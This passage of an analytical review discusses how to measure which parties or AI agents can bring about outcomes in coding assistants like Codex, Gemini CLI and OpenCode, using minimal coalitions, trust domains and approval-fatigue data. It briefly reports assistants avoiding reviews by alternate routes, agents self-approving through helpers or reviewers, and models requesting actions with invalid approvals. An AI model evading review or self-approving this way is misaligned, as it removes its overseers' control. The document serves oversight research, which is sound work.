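This works only if R(w) includes everyone who could stop the route. Wu and colleagues let the analyst leave out conditions that nobody chooses, such as a working power supply, but not a party who can still accept or refuse. Suppose again that the administrator in the payment case can freeze the account. The route through the assistant and the reviewer then also requires the administrator not to freeze it, so its R(w) includes all three agents. That set is not minimal because it contains {administrator}, which becomes the only minimal coalition,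 as in the earlier table of what each coalition can force.

### Trust domains

The parties in R(w) are *trust domains*. A trust domain consists of all the components under common control and counts as a single agent. Components are under common control if, for example, one party administers them, updates them or holds their keys.

Suppose any two of three managers can approve a payment. Under this rule, the minimal coalitions are the three pairs of managers. But an administrator who can reset all three managers' passwords can supply two approvals alone.

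Counting components can be equally misleading. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a transfer passes through an AI agent, a policy service, a payment interface and a connection to the ledger. If one team controls all four, that team alone is sufficient. If a second team controls the final check and the ledger connection, the transfer requires both teams, although there are still four components. Conversely, a single device can contain several trust domains if different parties control its parts.

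Wu and colleagues also applied the method to the design of a signing device from the security company Havenlon. A Linux computer sends the device a request, and a user and an online service each add a signature. One chip, the Arbiter, checks the signatures, and a second chip then signs the message. The Linux computer can also replace the certificates that the Arbiter uses to check signatures, so whoever controls that computer can supply both signatures.

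| Trust domain | Ordinary route | After replacing the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Linux computer | yes | yes |
| user | yes | no |
| online service | yes | no |
| Arbiter chip | yes | yes |
| signing chip | yes | yes |

The ordinary route requires five domains, and the certificate route requires only three of those five, so the three form the only minimal coalition among these routes. The Linux computer alone is not sufficient, because both chips are also needed.

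All three authors work for Havenlon, which also funded the research. Loyalty to the company is unlikely to explain the result, which reflects badly on the design by showing that the user and the online service are dispensable. But outsiders cannot inspect the code and design documents, so readers have to trust the authors' list of routes, and a missing route could mean that fewer parties are enough. The analysis also assumes that the two chips are separate. If one party can update the software on both, they form one domain, and the certificate route requires only two domains. The analysis covers the documented design and does not establish how customers' devices are set up.

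### Measuring 599 outcomes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding assistants already in use: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source program OpenCode. In each, a language model edits files and runs commands on a computer, and several settings determine what the model may do and when it needs approval. The study covered thirteen settings across the three programs.

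Chen and colleagues count *principals*, the people or AI agents who hold permissions and whose contributions can be told apart from everyone else's. In Codex, the principals are the assistant, the user who approves its requests, and an AI reviewer that can approve them instead.

The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, deleting a file outside the project folder, and deploying a new version of a program. They defined each outcome by its result, not by the tool that produces it. For example, a deletion counts only if the right files disappear and the others remain. They read the source code of a fixed version of each program and ran tests on it with artificial data, supplying approvals where a route needed them. They then worked out the minimal sufficient coalitions, if any, for each of the 7,787 combinations of outcome and setting.

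They derived three measures from these coalitions. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition that can bring about outcome x. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes principal p.

- *System Authority* is the share of outcomes that are possible at all: the number of possible outcomes divided by 599.
- *Authority Separation* is the average of m(x) over the possible outcomes.
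- *Principal Authority* is calculated for each principal as (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x), where the sum runs over all 599 outcomes and an outcome adds 0 if no minimal coalition includes p.

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. Joining a coalition that is already sufficient adds nothing to its score.

The available coalitions can change while a program runs, for instance when an assistant creates helper agents. Chen and colleagues therefore collect the minimal coalitions from every situation a setting allows. If {assistant} is minimal in one situation and {assistant, user} in another, both stay on the list, and m(x) is 1. Unlike the list for a simple game, this one can include one coalition that contains another. They assume monotonicity within each situation, on the usual grounds that members with nothing to do can stay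 idle.

### Three assistants compared

In Codex's first setting, "Ask for approval", the user reviews requests. In the second, "Approve for me", the AI reviewer does. The third, "Full Access", has no reviewer.

| Codex setting | One principal is enough | Two are necessary | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 |

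Under "Ask for approval", 597 outcomes are possible, so the measures are:

System Authority: 597/599 = 0.997

Authority Separation: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467

Principal Authority of the assistant: (318 × 1 + 279 × ½)/599 = 0.764

Principal Authority of the user: (279 × ½)/599 = 0.233

With Full Access, the first three figures are all exactly 1. The setting adds only two outcomes, far fewer than its name suggests. Its main effect is to remove the approval requirement from the 279 outcomes that had one.

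OpenCode has two settings, Build and Plan. Plan blocks the main assistant's ordinary file-editing tool, but the assistant can still run commands that change files. Chen and colleagues found the same 537 possible outcomes under both settings, and one principal was enough to bring about each of them. Both settings have a System Authority of 0.896 and an Authority Separation of 1, so a user who switches to Plan to protect files gets no added protection against these outcomes.

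A restriction makes an outcome impossible only if it blocks every way of bringing it about. Gemini CLI also has a setting called Plan, but its version removes the ability to run commands. The number of possible outcomes falls from 552 under the default setting to 76 under Plan.

Chen and colleagues found that assistants in Codex and OpenCode could avoid some reviews by reaching the same result another way, and reported this privately to the developers. Their figures already account for it. In Codex, a separate barrier still protected files outside the project folder, whatever form the request took.

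Gemini CLI can also add an AI reviewer to any of its settings. "Yolo" is the setting in which the user approves almost nothing.

| Gemini CLI setting | One principal is enough | Two are necessary | Three are necessary | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Default with AI reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Yolo with AI reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
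| Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

Adding the reviewer to the default setting leaves the same 552 outcomes possible, but 541 of them need one more principal. The other eleven finish before the review.

Authority Separation can be misleading on its own because it treats a person and an AI reviewer alike. Yolo with the AI reviewer scores higher than the default setting without one, even though it requires the user's approval for only seven outcomes instead of 473. For a company that wants people to keep control, a more useful measure is the user's Principal Authority, which is 0.395 under the default setting and 0.004 under Yolo with the reviewer.

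Plan also has a low Authority Separation, although it is the most restrictive setting in the table. It removes most of the outcomes that need two principals, so outcomes that one principal can bring about alone make up a larger share of the rest.

### Replication and separation

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. In *replication*, the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone. In *separation*, the existing agent now needs the new one to do it. Chen and colleagues illustrate both with a single outcome.

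| Design | Minimal coalitions | Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|
| one assistant | {A} | A: 1 |
| replication | {A}, {B} | A: 1, B: 1 |
| separation | {A, R} | A: ½, R: ½ |

Replication and separation both raise the number of agents from one to two. With replication, either agent can bring about the outcome alone, so an attacker can choose which one to deceive, and an operator who wants to prevent the outcome must stop both. Separation makes both agents necessary, so the attacker must deceive both and the operator needs to stop only one.

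Helper agents in these programs mostly have the same authority as the main assistant. A Codex assistant can create helpers with its own permissions, and each has the same Principal Authority as the assistant, 0.764 or 1 depending on the setting. If an assistant with Full Access creates ten helpers, eleven agents can each bring about all 599 outcomes. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to look through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main assistant. Gemini's Investigator, by contrast, can only read and search, and scores 0.115 without the AI reviewer.

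A helper's score measures what it can do once it exists. Chen and colleagues treat its creation as preparation, so the assistant that created it and gave it a task is not part of the coalition. In Hu and Shapley's command games, an assistant whose orders the helper must obey would have authority over it. The first description is useful for studying an attacker who takes over a running helper and doesn't need the assistant, and the second for studying what an assistant can do through the helper.

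A system can also require separation of duties without achieving it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents able to approve one another's requests can turn a rule requiring two agents into self-approval. An assistant that can create its own reviewer, or tell an existing one what to answer, is sufficient alone in practice.

### Whether copies count as several agents

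Suppose one copy of a model requests payments and a second copy approves them. Chen and colleagues would count two principals, as long as the copies' contributions can be distinguished. Wu and colleagues would count one trust domain if the same administrator controls both copies.

A third way is to count independent credential holders. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that require signed approvals. It treats each holder as one principal, however many AI agents are involved, and counts repeated signatures from the same holder once. The *authority cut* is the number of signers in the smallest sufficient set. It is 1 if a single signature is enough and 2 if any two of three signers must agree. According to the paper, this number is no longer valid if signers share credentials. If three agents sign with one shared key, an attacker who steals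 it can produce all three signatures.

Copies of the same model can also hold different information. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent holds the digits 12 and another holds 34, which together form the access code 1234. Both agents may run on the same model, but neither can reveal the whole code alone because each has only half of it in its input.

The right count therefore depends on the threat.

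| Threat | Two copies of one model count as |
|---|---|
| a thief steals one copy's credentials | two agents, if they do not share credentials |
| the administrator of both copies is dishonest | one |
| a flaw in the model makes both approve the same fake invoice | one |
| one copy leaks everything it knows | two, if each has only part of the secret |

A company that worries about several of these threats needs several tables of coalitions, even though its software is the same in each.

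### The two small games again

Principal Authority can distinguish the games G1 and G2, which the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices could not.

| Game | Minimal coalitions | Shapley–Shubik index of A, B, C | Principal Authority of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | {A, B}, {A, C} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| G2 | {A}, {B, C} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The scores in a row can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of a fixed total. For a single outcome, a score of 1 always means the agent can act alone. Principal Authority also avoids a fault of the Deegan–Packel index, which ranks B above A in the game with minimal coalitions {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {B, E}. Principal Authority gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1/2.

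Chen and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements. An agent in no minimal coalition scores 0. An agent whose minimal coalitions all have k members scores 1/k. An agent's score does not change if it gains further minimal coalitions that are no smaller than its smallest one. The third requirement means that only the size of the agent's smallest minimal coalition matters, so the second sets the score at 1 divided by that size.

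The third requirement is the debatable one. It makes sense for security, because someone who can delete a database alone is no less dangerous if they can also do it with help. But it means the score doesn't depend on the number of possible partners, so a reviewer who can work with any of a hundred assistants scores the same as one who can work with only one.

The score also doesn't show who has a veto. A has a veto in G1 but scores 1/2, the same as B and C. Everyone also scores 1/2 in the three-person majority game, where nobody has a veto. The dual of G1 is G2, so applying the same formula to the blocking coalitions of G1 gives A a score of 1 and B and C 1/2 each. Reporting both sets of scores would show who can bring about the outcome alone and who can prevent it alone.

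Averaging over 599 outcomes also loses information. Codex's AI reviewer and Gemini's under Yolo have nearly equal Principal Authority, at 0.457 and 0.450. But Codex's reviewer can bring about 134 of the outcomes alone, although its permissions are nominally read-only, while Gemini's can bring about none alone. Most of the 134 involve reading information, but some change things other than files, such as the settings of an open terminal. The score for Codex's reviewer is (134 + 279 × ½)/599. An attacker who took over this reviewer could bring about the 134 outcomes without the assistant.

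### Missed routes and changed settings

A successful test proves that a coalition is sufficient. To show that no smaller coalition is sufficient, the researchers must rule out every other route, and they may have missed some. A newly discovered route can only add possible outcomes or reduce the number of principals an outcome needs. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their System Authority figures as lower bounds and each m(x) as an upper bound.

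If the Codex assistant were found to be able to bring about 20 of the 279 reviewed outcomes alone, Authority Separation would fall from 1.467 to 1.434. The assistant's Principal Authority would rise from 0.764 to 0.780, and the user's would fall from 0.233 to 0.216. Authority Separation, which is an average, would instead rise slightly, to 1.469, if the two outcomes classed as impossible turned out to be possible with the user's approval.

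All 599 outcomes also have equal weight. One is printing a line's characters in reverse order, and another is reading a file that contains a secret password. A company could give more weight to the outcomes that would hurt it most, and might then rank the settings differently.

The study holds each setting fixed, whereas Wu and colleagues would treat changing a setting as one more route. If a Codex user can switch from "Approve for me" to Full Access, the user and the assistant together can bring about any outcome without the AI reviewer. Such changes are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Claude Code was not among the study's thirteen settings.

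### Reviewers who are not independent

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate principal, even if it is closely connected to the assistant. Someone worried about the supplier might instead treat an assistant and an AI reviewer from the same company as one trust domain. The last column shows Authority Separation recalculated on that basis from the published counts.

| Setting | Counted separately | Assistant and AI reviewer counted as one |
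|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 1.467 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 1.467 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 1.857 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI reviewer | 2.837 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI reviewer | 1.993 | 1.013 |

The AI reviewers no longer have any effect. This calculation is right if the supplier might be dishonest or an attacker could corrupt both systems at once. It is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because a reviewer from the same company may still notice what the assistant overlooked.

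### Approval by habit

People can be poor reviewers even when they are independent. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which it replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

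The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person's approval to the automated check would raise m(x) from 2 to 3 but block only about half a percentage point more of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published these figures, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The dangerous commands also came from the experimenters, not from a model trying to deceive its reviewer. The check missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

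Research from outside the company suggests the same about people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

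A user who approves everything could still refuse, so this doesn't make the tables of coalitions wrong. But in Anthropic's experiment, an assistant that needed a person's approval to run a dangerous command would have been given approval 86% of the time.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, two language models that received invalid approvals still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The payment tool and others like it applied a fixed rule to check the signatures, and carried out none of these requests. Such a tool can check who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true. If any two of three signers can approve a $100 expense refund, two dishonest signers can make the company pay for an expense that nobody was entitled to claim.
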